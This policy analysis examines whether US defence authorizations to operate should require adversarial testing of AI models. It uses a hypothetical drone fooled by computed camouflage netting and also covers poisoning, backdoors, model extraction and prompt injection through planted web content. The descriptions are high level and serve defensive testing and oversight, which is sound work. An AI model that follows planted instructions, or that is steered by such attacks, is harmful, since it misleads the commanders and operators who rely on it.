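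No public record seems to show that an authorizing official has used results from GARD, HEART or SABER in deciding whether to sign. This is only weak evidence that none has, since authorization packages are rarely public and programs have good reason to keep their models' weaknesses secret. But programs don't have to use a voluntary tool, and red-teaming a few systems is no substitute for testing every model.

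### Does an attack test count as a cybersecurity result?

Suppose the army tests the drone with netting and the model misses 70% of the vehicles. DoD's 2022 instruction gives several people a part in getting test results to the authorizing official. The heads of the services and agencies must provide the results of cybersecurity testing from development, operational testing and later use, and acquisition programs must submit theirs too. The operational test director must make sure that operational findings enter the Risk Management Framework (RMF) process. Authorizing officials are supposed to oversee the findings and make sure the package records them.

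The instruction's two requirements to send results to the authorizing official apply to "cybersecurity" results. The same instruction places "user or functionality testing" under a different policy. A tester who sees the netting result as a measure of how well the model functions could therefore put it in the operational test report and send nothing to the official.

There is a good argument that the netting result belongs with cybersecurity. A table in DoD's guidebook lists what each kind of certification depends on, and its cybersecurity column includes data poisoning, worst-case behaviour and adversarial inputs. The Tailoring Guide, which DoD's cybersecurity staff wrote, lists evasion among the threats to AI systems. An enemy who computes a pattern from stolen model parameters is also doing something much closer to hacking than to ordinary concealment.

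The opposing argument rests on DoD's definition of cybersecurity risk, which requires a cyberattack or a breach within an organization's network. DoD is also firmer about poisoning than about evasion in the guidebook's text. It writes that a cyber authority to operate "will depend on" data security and on avoiding poisoned data, but it makes no such statement about adversarial inputs, which appear only in the table.

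The first argument is better, because the purpose of the authorization is to let an official weigh what an enemy could do to the system. But a busy test team will probably follow the definitions and its own habits. On a cautious reading, the drone's results would divide like this:

| Test | Likely tester | Does the result have to reach the official as a cybersecurity result? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder tries to change the training images on the ground server | Cyber test team | Yes |
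| Someone copies the model through an analyst's stolen account | Cyber test team | Yes |
| A team searches the finished model for a backdoor | Developmental testers | Probably |
| The drone flies over trucks under computed netting | Operational or live fire testers | Unclear |
| The drone flies over trucks in snow | Developmental or operational testers | Probably not |

DoD may have settled the question in a document that the public can't read. In February 2025, it left AI-specific cyber risks to a forthcoming third version of its guidebook on cyber developmental testing. The Tailoring Guide lists that version as issued in June 2025, on a site that requires a department access card. Program staff can check whether the new version classes evasion as a cyber test.

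### Other ways into the package

The result could reach the official without the label. The 2022 instruction says the security assessment report includes results from developmental and operational tests, and it doesn't limit that passage to cybersecurity. Read literally, the passage covers the netting and snow results. In practice, the assessor is reporting on security controls and has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of test results bear on them. If no control in the security plan mentions fooling the model, the netting result has no obvious place in the report.

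The Tailoring Guide offers a more direct way to get test results to the official who signs. In the passage on developing a model, DoD says that the team "should" put the results of the model's testing, evaluation, validation and verification in the authorization package. That would include a netting test, but it is advice, not a requirement. DoD uses "must" for the model's cybersecurity assessment, which again raises the question of what counts as part of that assessment. An official who isn't responsible for the model's performance may not press for the other results.

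A test result can also lose important detail when it is summarized for the official who signs. The test team might report that the model missed 700 of 1,000 vehicles under netting whose pattern two engineers computed in three weeks from the model's captured parameters. A summary that the model "showed reduced performance under some camouflage conditions" would be accurate, but the official could not learn from it that an enemy with a modest laboratory could hide most of its vehicles.

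In a large program, the authorizing official decides before production starts. According to the DoD guidebook, leaders review the full operational test results later, when they decide whether to produce at the full rate. The official may therefore sign based on developmental tests and an early look at operations, months before anyone flies the drone over an opponent who is trying to hide.

The official can still act on a late result, because DoD expects test findings throughout a system's life and lets officials revoke an authorization at any time. But if the model is retrained monthly, a September report on a test filmed in March would describe a version that the aircraft stopped using months earlier.

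## What happens to model testing when authorization is made faster?

DoD is speeding up authorization by automating scans, sharing evidence between officials and letting approved pipelines release updates without a new decision each time. These changes keep the evidence about software more current. But none of the published plans adds adversarial testing of machine learning models, and pressure to deploy quickly gives programs another reason to skip it.

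### Five phases and ten tenets

The Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on 24 September 2025, complaining that the Risk Management Framework (RMF) relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The new construct has five phases. A chart, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches them to the old steps:

| Phase | RMF steps | Main security work |
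|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | Build security into the system's architecture |
| Build | Implement | Put the secure design into practice |
| Test | Assess | Validate and stress-test the system before it is fully operational |
| Onboard | Authorize | Switch on automated monitoring at deployment |
| Operations | Monitor | Watch dashboards and respond to alerts |

The construct keeps all seven RMF steps in the same order. Georgianna Shea, a technologist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called it "a rearranging of current processes under a new name" in Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*. She wanted penetration testing in the design phase and measurable targets in the build phase.

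DoD's 2022 instruction on the RMF is probably still in force, although the evidence is indirect. *Outpaced*, an August 2026 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), still cites the instruction on who is responsible for what (Carroll, 2026). The announcement of the construct gives authorizing officials no new duties, so a program that ignored the instruction would have little to follow instead.

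The ten tenets are automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring, DevSecOps (building security checks into continuous development and release), cyber survivability, training, shared services and inheritance, operationalization, reciprocity and cybersecurity assessments. The announcement, the chart and DoD CIO's *Strategic Tenets* do not mention AI or machine learning models.

Two passages could allow an attack test. The tenet on assessments calls for "threat-informed testing", and patterned netting is a threat. The chart includes penetration testing only for "high risk systems", which might not include a cheap surveillance drone. Even if the drone qualified, the testers could attack only the ground server.

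Much of the effect on model testing depends on which controls are on DoD's short list of the most important ones, called critical controls. Carroll urges the department to publish the list. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the list includes CA-8 or SA-11(2), the two controls that an owner could most easily turn into an attack test.

### What can run continuously?

An ordinary authorization describes a system as it was on one day. Katie Arrington, then DoD's acting chief information officer, complained that "everything is like a snapshot in time" while software changes with every patch. Her complaint applies even more strongly to a model whose parameters all change every month.

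Under continuous authorization, an official approves how a team builds and monitors its software, and the team can then release updates without seeking approval for each one. Carroll traces the idea to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that received such an approval in 2018. DoD's 2024 criteria require continuous monitoring of security controls, active cyber defence and DevSecOps practices. The first authorization is no easier to get, but later updates are much faster.

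This works well for ordinary software if the pipeline runs the same useful checks on every release. For the drone, the official would approve the retraining pipeline and might never look at version 8. Version 8 would then reach the 40 aircraft if it passed the pipeline's own checks.

Some measurements suit this arrangement much better than others:

| Measurement | How often it could run | What it reveals about netting |
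|---|---|---|
| Software versions and known flaws | Daily | Nothing |
| Hash of the model's file | Whenever an aircraft starts up | Nothing |
| Queries to the ground server | Constantly | Possible copying of the model, which could help an enemy design netting |
| Number of vehicles detected | Constantly | A drop, which might instead mean less traffic |
| Detections compared with a person's labels | A daily sample | Netting that the enemy is already using |
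| Digital attack on stored video | Every new version | How easily a computed pattern fools that version in simulation |
| Flights over real netting | Once or twice a year | How well the printed pattern works outdoors |

A dashboard that showed only the first three rows could be entirely green while the model missed most of the trucks.

The digital attack would be fairly easy to automate. Suppose the program computes a pattern by going through 1,000 stored pictures 200 times. That takes 200,000 calculations, or about 33 minutes at 100 a second. The pipeline could run the attack overnight and block any version that failed too often.

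Field tests are harder to fit in. If a version stays in use for L days and its test result arrives t days after its release, the share of its service life during which the official has that result is:

max(0, 1 − t/L)

With monthly retraining, each version's service life, L, is 30 days. If testing starts at release, a digital attack that takes one day gives results that can be used for the remaining 97% of that life. A field test that takes 20 days leaves 33%, and one that takes 45 days ends after the version has been replaced. The program could test before release instead, but each version would then reach the troops later.

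Continuous authorization could lead to more attack testing than a three-year authorization does. If a pipeline released a model every month and tested each one with a digital attack, it would run that test 36 times in three years. But DoD's criteria, as Carroll describes them, don't require the test, so a pipeline could also release 36 models without testing any of them against attack.

It is also unclear how many programs monitor anything continuously. Carroll writes that DoD has required continuous monitoring since 2014 but that programs rarely achieve it, because the work is often manual and the same few staff are needed for other tasks.

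### When one official accepts another's evidence

Reciprocity means that one organization accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. If the army has already checked how the drone's software encrypts its storage, the navy has little reason to check again.

In practice, officials often repeat the work. Carroll gives three reasons. Officials want different controls and documents, even for similar systems. They have trouble finding and reading each other's packages and working out what differs in the new setting. They also have no strong incentive to try.

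Congress has pushed for more reuse. In the fiscal year 2023 defence act, it created a presumption that an approved cloud service is adequate for other agencies, and in the 2025 act it told the military to develop a policy of accepting other components' security analysis. Carroll would go further and let every military service use a system after one authorization, provided the system belongs to a defined class and meets the critical controls, with exceptions for cases such as nuclear command and control.

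An encryption check carries over well from one service to another because the same code encrypts files the same way everywhere. The result of an attack test, however, depends on the scene as well as the model. Suppose the army tested its drone against patterned netting from 100 metres, where a truck is 60 pixels long in the picture. The navy flies the same model at 300 metres, where the truck is 20 pixels long and covers a ninth of the area. The fine details of the pattern blur together, so netting that hid 70% of trucks in the army's test might hide very few from the navy.

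The navy is still at risk, because an enemy could compute a coarser pattern for the greater height. The navy should treat a successful attack on the army's drone as a warning that the model can be fooled. It should give a failed attack much less weight, because the failure shows only that a particular pattern didn't work under the army's conditions.

Sharing a model also spreads its weaknesses. If five organizations fly version 8, an enemy that captures one aircraft can design netting to use against all five. A second official who accepts the army's package should ask what the army tested and who else uses the model.

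Carroll explains that an authorization covers people, processes and technology in a specific mission, so using the same software for another mission requires a separate authorization. This currently offers some protection, because the official deciding on the second authorization can ask for a new attack test. Automatic reciprocity would remove that opportunity. Carroll proposes continuous attacks by AI agents, which could make up for this loss if the agents attacked the model as well as the computers around it.

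### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that ranks speed above several other concerns. In it, the Department of War (2026) states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means making a model behave as people intend.

Three of its orders bear on model testing:

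- The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- The department must remove "blockers", which include authorizations to operate and test and evaluation. CDAO is to work with the chief information officer on "rapid ATO reciprocity".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

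Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, lists the 30-day schedule as a primary criterion for future purchases. The schedule concerns frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, so it doesn't apply to the drone's small vehicle finder. But 30 days is very little time for independent testers to plan and carry out attacks and report to the official, unless the supplier gives them the model before its release.

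The waiver power could affect the drone because most of the rules in earlier sections come from DoD instructions and manuals, not from statutes. The board could presumably waive the manual's requirement to include evasion and poisoning in live fire tests, but not the live fire test itself where federal law requires one. It could also waive parts of the RMF instruction, though federal law would still require an information security program.

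The Department of War also ordered one new kind of model test. It gave CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a primary criterion for purchases. It set no similar criterion for resistance to attack. The other measures it ordered cover deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission.

One project under the strategy, Swarm Forge, could still produce attack tests. It pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting "with and against" AI. A unit asked to defeat a model that detects vehicles might well think of covering vehicles with netting. The memorandum doesn't say whether an authorizing official would see the result.

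The strategy may also change the guidance on model performance. CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, which presumably includes the Responsible AI Toolkit. In a speech quoted by Air University, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful, lawful and "employed securely". Secure use could include resistance to attack, but he didn't say so.

### What the new pipelines scan

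The army opened Project Gatekeeper to vendors on 23 October 2026. A company can submit its code to an army platform before it bids for a contract. The platform tests the code in isolated software environments and reports any problems, ideally within minutes. Gabriele Chiulli, the army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get a "green check mark" from the testing pipeline (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

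Chiulli had described the scans in September. According to MeriTalk, the pipelines examine code in depth, apply security and compliance checks and produce documents for the authorization package. Chiulli also wanted better visibility into software bills of materials. Officials still decide whether to accept the risk. An army architect told reporters in October that the aim isn't to lower the security requirements.

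The army plans to add frontier AI models to strengthen the scanning tools, combine the tools' reports and help decide what to fix first. These models could help against poisoning, since they might detect tampering in the drone's training code that an ordinary scanner would miss. Reading the code still wouldn't reveal the netting weakness.

DoD is also trying out AI agents that prepare the paperwork. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type "massive pages of documents" (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He said an authorization can take up to two years, by which time the software or model may be out of date.

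The public descriptions of these efforts come to this:

| Effort | What it examines or produces | Attack on a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct | Critical controls, vulnerabilities and monitoring data; penetration tests of high-risk systems | Not mentioned |
| Project Gatekeeper | Code, compliance with security rules, software components | Not mentioned |
| AI agents for ATO paperwork | Compliance documents | Not mentioned |

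The army could add a digital attack to Gatekeeper. Unlike a code scanner, the attack would need the model's parameters, suitable pictures and a definition of failure.

Automated paperwork is risky because AI agents can make any package look complete. Carroll writes that authorizing officials, who may be responsible for hundreds of systems, treat complete and familiar documents as a sign of a careful program. An agent asked how the drone meets SI-10, the control on checking inputs, could write three good paragraphs about rejecting frames of the wrong size without telling the official anything about netting.

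The agents could also give engineers more time for security work. Carroll points out that engineers who reformat documents for each official have less time for the security problems that AI systems raise. An agent that saves the drone's engineers two weeks of paperwork could let them spend those weeks attacking the model to test it, but only if somebody assigns them to do so.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. By July 2026 the site had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards.

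At the launch, the department said that every tool on the site was certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. An impact level indicates how sensitive the information in a cloud service may be. DefenseScoop (2025) explained the certification as meaning that the tools are "secure and approved for operational use". Google Cloud (2025) said more precisely that the Level 5 authorization belongs to its commercial cloud.

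That authorization covers how the cloud protects what a soldier types, but not how the model responds to prompt injection. Gemini on GenAI.mil can draw on Google Search results, which the department presents as a way to make answers more reliable. An attacker could plant instructions on a web page that turns up in those results, and the cloud's encryption and access controls wouldn't stop the model from following them.

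The department has also cited the certification in response to a question about how staff may use the tools. In *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, NOTUS asked whether staff could use ChatGPT for targeting or intelligence analysis. An official replied that the site's tools were certified at Level 5 but did not address those uses.

An earlier Air Force authorization followed the same pattern. U.S. Space Force's *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA's eJARVIS* describes an assistant for energy data that in early 2024 became one of the first generative AI applications with an ATO. Its later move from Impact Level 4 to Impact Level 5 widened the range of data it could analyse. These levels classify the data a system handles and do not measure how hard its model is to manipulate.

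Grok is the only case here in which the recorded objections concerned attacks on a model. The objections were to reported plans to use Grok on classified systems, not to its certification for GenAI.mil. Unnamed officials said Grok was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models, according to Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a team at the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, warned of a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

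Senator Elizabeth Warren took up these concerns in a letter to Hegseth. Warren (2026) wrote that the National Security Agency had also raised concerns. In a passage quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, she asked what safeguards would protect Grok from "data poisoning attacks".

These reports don't include a success rate or explain how anyone tested the model, so they are weak evidence that Grok is easier to poison than its rivals. They do show that some officials outside the authorization process were rightly asking whether the model could be poisoned. There seems to be no public evidence that an authorizing official weighed an attack test before approving any model on GenAI.mil.

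### The army's command and control prototype

In July 2025 the army hired Anduril, a defence technology company, to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that gathers battlefield data and helps commanders make decisions. Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies worked with Anduril. Chiulli, then the army's chief technology officer and the system's authorizing official, reviewed an early version and signed a memo on 5 September.

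He found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. He wrote that the army couldn't control who saw what, and he wanted it to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access unnoticed, according to The Sunday Guardian.

Reuters (2025) reported that any user could potentially reach sensitive classified information and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the army hadn't assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities to review.

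All of these faults concern accounts, logs and code. None of the published passages covers whether an enemy could fool a model, which matters for this system. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by March 2026 soldiers were using Anduril's software to feed aerial surveillance video into NGC2. If a model labels vehicles in that video, camouflage netting could cause a commander to receive false information.

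Fixing every fault described in the published passages would still leave the model's resistance to attack unknown. Chiulli can't fairly be blamed for leaving this out, because an official who can't tell who is using a system has a more urgent problem, and an intruder could change a model's labels without any netting.

The army quickly responded that it had already mitigated several of the risks, and Anduril said the memo described an outdated version, according to Stone. Reuters reported that the Palantir cloud service under NGC2 might receive a continuous authorization the following week. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes one person who argued that the army should raise such concerns in discussion instead of writing them down. A written record lets the next official check whether anyone fixed the faults, though discussion might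 be faster.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026 every NGC2 application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, and that cyber teams kept scanning new software afterwards. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defences alongside its tests. These checks address the memo's main complaints. A technical review could include an attack on a model, but Axios doesn't report one.

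### What delay costs

One argument for faster authorization is that it improves security, because a software fix protects nobody while it waits. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who "firmly believed" that civilians had died because of software faults whose fixes were waiting for authorization. This is one person's judgment and hard to check, but delayed fixes could plausibly lead to deaths.

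The same can happen with a model. Suppose version 8 of the drone's vehicle finder, trained on pictures of netting, misses 30% of the trucks hidden under it, down from 70%. If the drones fly over 500 such trucks a month, delaying the new version means 200 more missed trucks a month, or 600 over a three-month review. During that time, the enemy could keep using netting that the contractor had already learned to counter.

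Nobody knows how much delay the process causes overall. Carroll looked for government data on how long authorizations take and found no benchmarks. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey covered 20 projects. Some took up to 36 months, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or website access. In Carroll's rough breakdown, first-time applicants lose the most time early on, while they look for an official, get access to the right forms and find out which controls the official cares about.

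None of that early work involves testing, so DoD could publish the forms, list the officials and share the encryption results without dropping any attack tests. A slow authorization also isn't necessarily careful. In Carroll's hypothetical drone swarm, an assessor who knows nothing about AI spends a week or two on the system, and the package then waits for months before the official returns it because documents are missing.

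The case for caution is strongest where faster authorization removes a check that would have found faults. Chiulli's memo is a good example, since an official examined a prototype and found faults serious enough for the army to act on. Carroll accepts this point and rejects a Defense Innovation Board proposal to skip security checks before use and make vendors pay for failures, because a fine can't undo the loss of sensitive data or lives.

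Automatic responses can also do harm. Under the construct, a watch officer can disconnect a high-risk system, and Shea warned that this could remove a vital capability at a key moment. An enemy might try to trigger a disconnection. If the drone's dashboard raised an alarm whenever detections fell sharply, the enemy could put out netting to get the drones grounded, even if the netting did not hide any trucks for long.

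New legal deadlines may push officials further toward signing without tests. Carroll writes that authorizing officials used to bear no responsibility for delay, so their safest choice was to ask for more documents. In section 1521 of the fiscal year 2026 defence act, Congress required timelines, appeals and written justification for delays. That should discourage needless waiting. But if the official authorizing the drone waits three weeks for a netting test that no rule clearly requires, the official may have to justify the delay in writing, while signing without the test would meet the deadline.

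## Should an authorization require attack tests of the model?

An authorization should probably require attack tests, at least for systems whose models an enemy has good reason to fool. With a clear rule, an official wouldn't have to justify a three-week wait for a netting test. The rule should require a test result but not set the same pass mark for every model, because whether a model passes depends heavily on which attacker the testers assume.

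### Three places to put the test

DoD could assign the duty to test in three ways:

- **Through the authorization.** The authorizing official couldn't sign without a result. The nearest public proposal is a House subcommittee's draft from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would combine adversarial testing and faster authorization in one process, but only for AI on platforms that the whole department shares.
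- **Through test and evaluation (T&E).** Testers would attack the model as part of their normal work and send the official the result. This is roughly the current arrangement, though DoD's firmest orders to attack a model apply only to live fire tests. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a way to bring the results together.
- **Through a separate accreditation.** Specialists would approve the model before anyone put it into a system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, announced a pilot of this kind in 2024.

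None of these groups has argued for its approach in quite these terms, and DoD could combine all three.

### A gate with a name on it

The main advantage of the authorization is that a program can't avoid it. The surveillance drone may avoid live fire testing, the operational test director's list and the reviews of autonomous weapons, but the army can't use it without an ATO.

One identifiable person also signs each ATO. Representative Don Bacon told a May 2025 hearing that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). He was talking about AI in general, but his point applies to the netting, because testers and cybersecurity staff can each leave it to the other. Someone has to run the test if the official can't sign the ATO without the result.

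Voluntary checks don't seem to work very well. In a 2021 memo, DoD asked military AI projects to follow six principles, which include monitoring. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

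The first objection is that many authorizing officials don't know enough about machine learning to judge an attack test. The evidence for this is only indirect. GAO found that DoD's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the others. If DoD can't staff that division, it will probably also struggle to find enough authorizing officials who understand adversarial patterns.

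But an official needs to know what the attacker had and how often the attack worked, not how to compute the attack pattern. They can likewise understand that a tester got into the server room without knowing how to pick a lock. The shortage of experts is a bigger problem for a separate accreditation, which would need a team of specialists to examine every model.

Workload is a more serious objection. Suppose an official is responsible for 200 systems, and 20 of them contain a model that a contractor retrains every month. The official would receive 240 attack results a year, or about one every working day. At two hours each, reading them would take 12 working weeks. If the official read only the results that exceeded a set limit, and one in ten did, the work would shrink to 48 hours a year, but somebody would first have to agree on the limit.

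### How one model can pass and fail

DoD has no agreed pass mark for attacks on a model, and a single number wouldn't be enough. Suppose the army compares version 7 of the drone's model with a rival model that is worse at finding ordinary vehicles but harder to fool. Testers film vehicles under netting and assume four different attackers:

| What the attacker uses | Version 7 misses | Rival model misses | Passes with a 25% limit | Passes with a 40% limit |
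|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random pattern | 15% | 24% | Both | Both |
| A pattern based on 500 of the model's answers | 20% | 27% | Version 7 only | Both |
| A pattern based on 10,000 answers with confidence scores | 50% | 32% | Neither | Rival only |
| A pattern based on the model's parameters | 70% | 38% | Neither | Rival only |

The figures are invented, but they show that which attacker the test assumes can determine which model the army buys. A contractor that sold version 7 would want the test to assume an attacker with 500 answers, while its competitor would want it to assume one who had captured an aircraft.

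The official could try to weight the attackers by how likely they are. Suppose the enemy covers every vehicle and has the model's parameters with probability p. Otherwise it uses random patterns. The average miss rates are:

version 7: 15% × (1 − p) + 70% × p

rival: 24% × (1 − p) + 38% × p

Version 7 is better when p is below about 22%, and the rival is better above that. The official might reasonably put p at 5% when the drones enter service and at 60% on the day one comes down in enemy territory. The better choice would then switch from version 7 to the rival, even though neither model had changed.

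The result also depends on how long the program pays testers to look for an attack. Two engineers might need three days to find a pattern that hides 35% of vehicles from version 7, and three weeks to find one that hides 70%. With a 40% limit, the model would pass a three-day test but fail a three-week test.

The scoring method in DoD's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* has the same problem. Assessors score each risk by its probability and consequence. In the guide's worked example, a risk with extreme consequences scores 12 if it is "likely" (51% to 80%) and 4 if it is "very unlikely" (up to 20%). One of the guide's sample thresholds requires every risk to score below 6.

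Suppose the drone's owner rates a missed armoured vehicle as an extreme consequence and uses the miss rate under netting as the probability. Version 7 scores 4 and passes against the attacker with 500 answers, but scores 12 and fails against the attacker with the parameters. The probability bands are also very broad for this purpose, since a model that misses one vehicle in five gets the lowest rating.

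These numbers are a good argument against a universal pass mark, but not against requiring the test. Authorizing officials already accept known risks without a formula for how much risk is too much, so the 70% figure is useful to them even if nobody has decided in advance how to respond to it.

### Attaching evidence to claims

Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked in DoD's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, start from the problem that different teams test different things. A penetration testing team may look only for familiar software flaws in a robot, while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. If neither notices that an adversarial patch could make the robot move dangerously, the robot passes both reviews.

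Their solution is to organize the evidence around claims. An assurance claim is a statement that the people affected by a system need enough confidence in, and an assurance case is the argument and evidence that it is true. The top claim is always that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life, if used within its defined scope. The developer divides this into smaller claims, gathers evidence for each, and keeps the case up to date after the system enters service.

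For the drone, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 85% of vehicles without netting | It found 900 of 1,000 in an independent test | Supported |
| The aircraft run only the approved version | Matching hashes on all 40 aircraft | Supported |
| The training pictures contain no planted trigger | Supplier records and a check of 600 labels | Partly supported |
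| An enemy with a captured aircraft can't hide more than 40% of its vehicles | None | Unsupported |

The last row shows the main benefit. Its empty evidence column prompts a reviewer to ask for a test that a list of satisfied controls would omit because nobody thought to require it.

However, someone has to write the claim first. Kapusta and colleagues ask for rigorous red-teaming and list adversarial machine learning assessments among the extra documents that AI systems may need, but they don't prescribe particular tests, acceptable levels of risk or who does what. A developer could also define the drone's scope as "vehicles with no deceptive covering". The top claim might then be true, but it would be useless against an enemy that covers its vehicles with netting. Reviewers should therefore check that the scope includes an opponent.

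The framework would work alongside existing processes, and several offices could use the same evidence, so it might save time. It is still a proposal, and its developers acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply it.

### NGA's accreditation of models

NGA's pilot, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), covers models that work with geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which includes satellite and aerial images. The drone's vehicle finder does similar work, but there is no sign that the pilot applies to army drones.

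According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". By this wording, accreditors examine how a team builds and tests its models, but might not test the models themselves. DefenseScoop (2024) described the aim more broadly, as a new government standard for assessing the robustness and reliability of computer vision models.

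It isn't clear whether NGA's pilot includes attack tests. A thorough review of test procedures would cover whether the team attacks its own models, and "robustness" may well include this. However, when NGA later summarized the pilot's aims, it named reliability, safety and trustworthiness, but not security. Federal News Network (2024) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said the idea was to make sure everyone who handled its code understood that "we're staying principled". There seem to be no published criteria or results that would settle this.

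Accrediting the procedure has an advantage for a model that changes every month. Specialists could approve the contractor's attack test once, and the contractor could then run it on every new version without 12 accreditations a year. But a model can do badly on an accredited test, and the authorizing official would still need to know that version 8 missed 70% of the vehicles.

### What Congress has ordered

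Congress has ordered DoD to do more about the security of AI, but hasn't clearly required attack tests or linked them to the ATO. The main provisions are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025:

| Section | What DoD must do | Deadline | Attacks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Put a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy into effect | 16 June 2026 | Extraction, tampering, prompt injection, supply chain attacks and others |
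| 1512 | Report to Congress on its current practices | 31 August 2026 | None individually |
| 1513 | Develop a security framework and apply it to contractors | None, but a progress update was due on 16 June 2026 | Data poisoning, adversarial tampering, theft |
| 1533 | Develop a standard way to assess AI models | 1 June 2027 | None |
| 1533 | Assess every major AI system | 1 January 2028 | None |

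Evasion isn't on any of these lists. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) introduces its list of threats with "including", so DoD could add evasion. The policy must also contain testing standards that protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Netting over a truck arguably manipulates the model, but a narrow reader could say the enemy manipulated only the truck.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is less helpful because it calls for security in proportion to the risks from an AI system "being stolen or tampered with". An enemy can hang up a net to fool the model without doing either. Both sections do require training on threats specific to AI, which could help with the shortage of expertise.

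DoD doesn't seem to have published the policy, and there is no clear public evidence of whether it met the June and August deadlines. It could have met them and sent the report and the update to the committees privately.

Commentators disagree about how willingly DoD will carry out these orders. Lawfare describes AI cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon broadly agree. But section 1513 tells DoD to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI down, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect from Hegseth's January memorandum that the department will favour speed.

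Section 1533 comes closest to a separate accreditation. A team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must set performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, with different levels of assessment for different risks. The team could include attack tests in those procedures, but Congress doesn't require it to. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress also set no minimum standard of performance.

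The drone would probably fall outside the mandatory assessment because too few people would use it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) counts an AI system as "major" only if, among other conditions, at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Forty small drones might have 100 operators. A model that finds targets for a small unit would not qualify, though a chatbot that drafts emails easily could. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same concern about powerful systems that only a few people can use.

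The House subcommittee's draft for fiscal year 2027 contains three relevant proposals:

- **Rapid deployment.** DoD would aim to put new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include adversarial testing, but the draft doesn't say that a bad result would block authorization. This would suit GenAI.mil but not the drone.
- **Vulnerability reports.** People would have to report any exploitable weakness in an AI system that could materially affect a mission. The netting weakness fits this definition well, although it has no place in the public register of software flaws. For weaknesses that need a department-wide response, DoD would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.
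- **Use of force.** DoD would update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that materially influences decisions about using force. The new policy would require testing in proportion to the risk, and procedures for putting systems into use quickly after their models or data change. The drone's labels could bring it under this policy.

None of this was law as of 17 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act. The final text may therefore be quite different.

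### A sketch of a usable requirement

The requirement below is a synthesis. No source proposes all of it, and the numbers are examples for the drone:

| Part | What it could say for the drone | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Test against random netting, a pattern from 10,000 answers, and a pattern from the model's parameters | NIST's control SA-11(2), which has owners specify "known or assumed threats" |
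| Test set | Film at least 200 different vehicles that the contractor has never seen, with and without netting | DoD's operational test manual, which requires an independent dataset |
| Failure rate | Report the share of vehicles missed for each attacker, with an interval, and compare it with limits that the official set beforehand | NIST's outline for its AI overlays, on metrics for resilience; DoD's risk guide, which leaves thresholds to the decision maker |
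| Retest trigger | Run a digital attack on every retrained version, and repeat the outdoor test every year, after a major change and after the loss of an aircraft | Kapusta and colleagues, who call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear |
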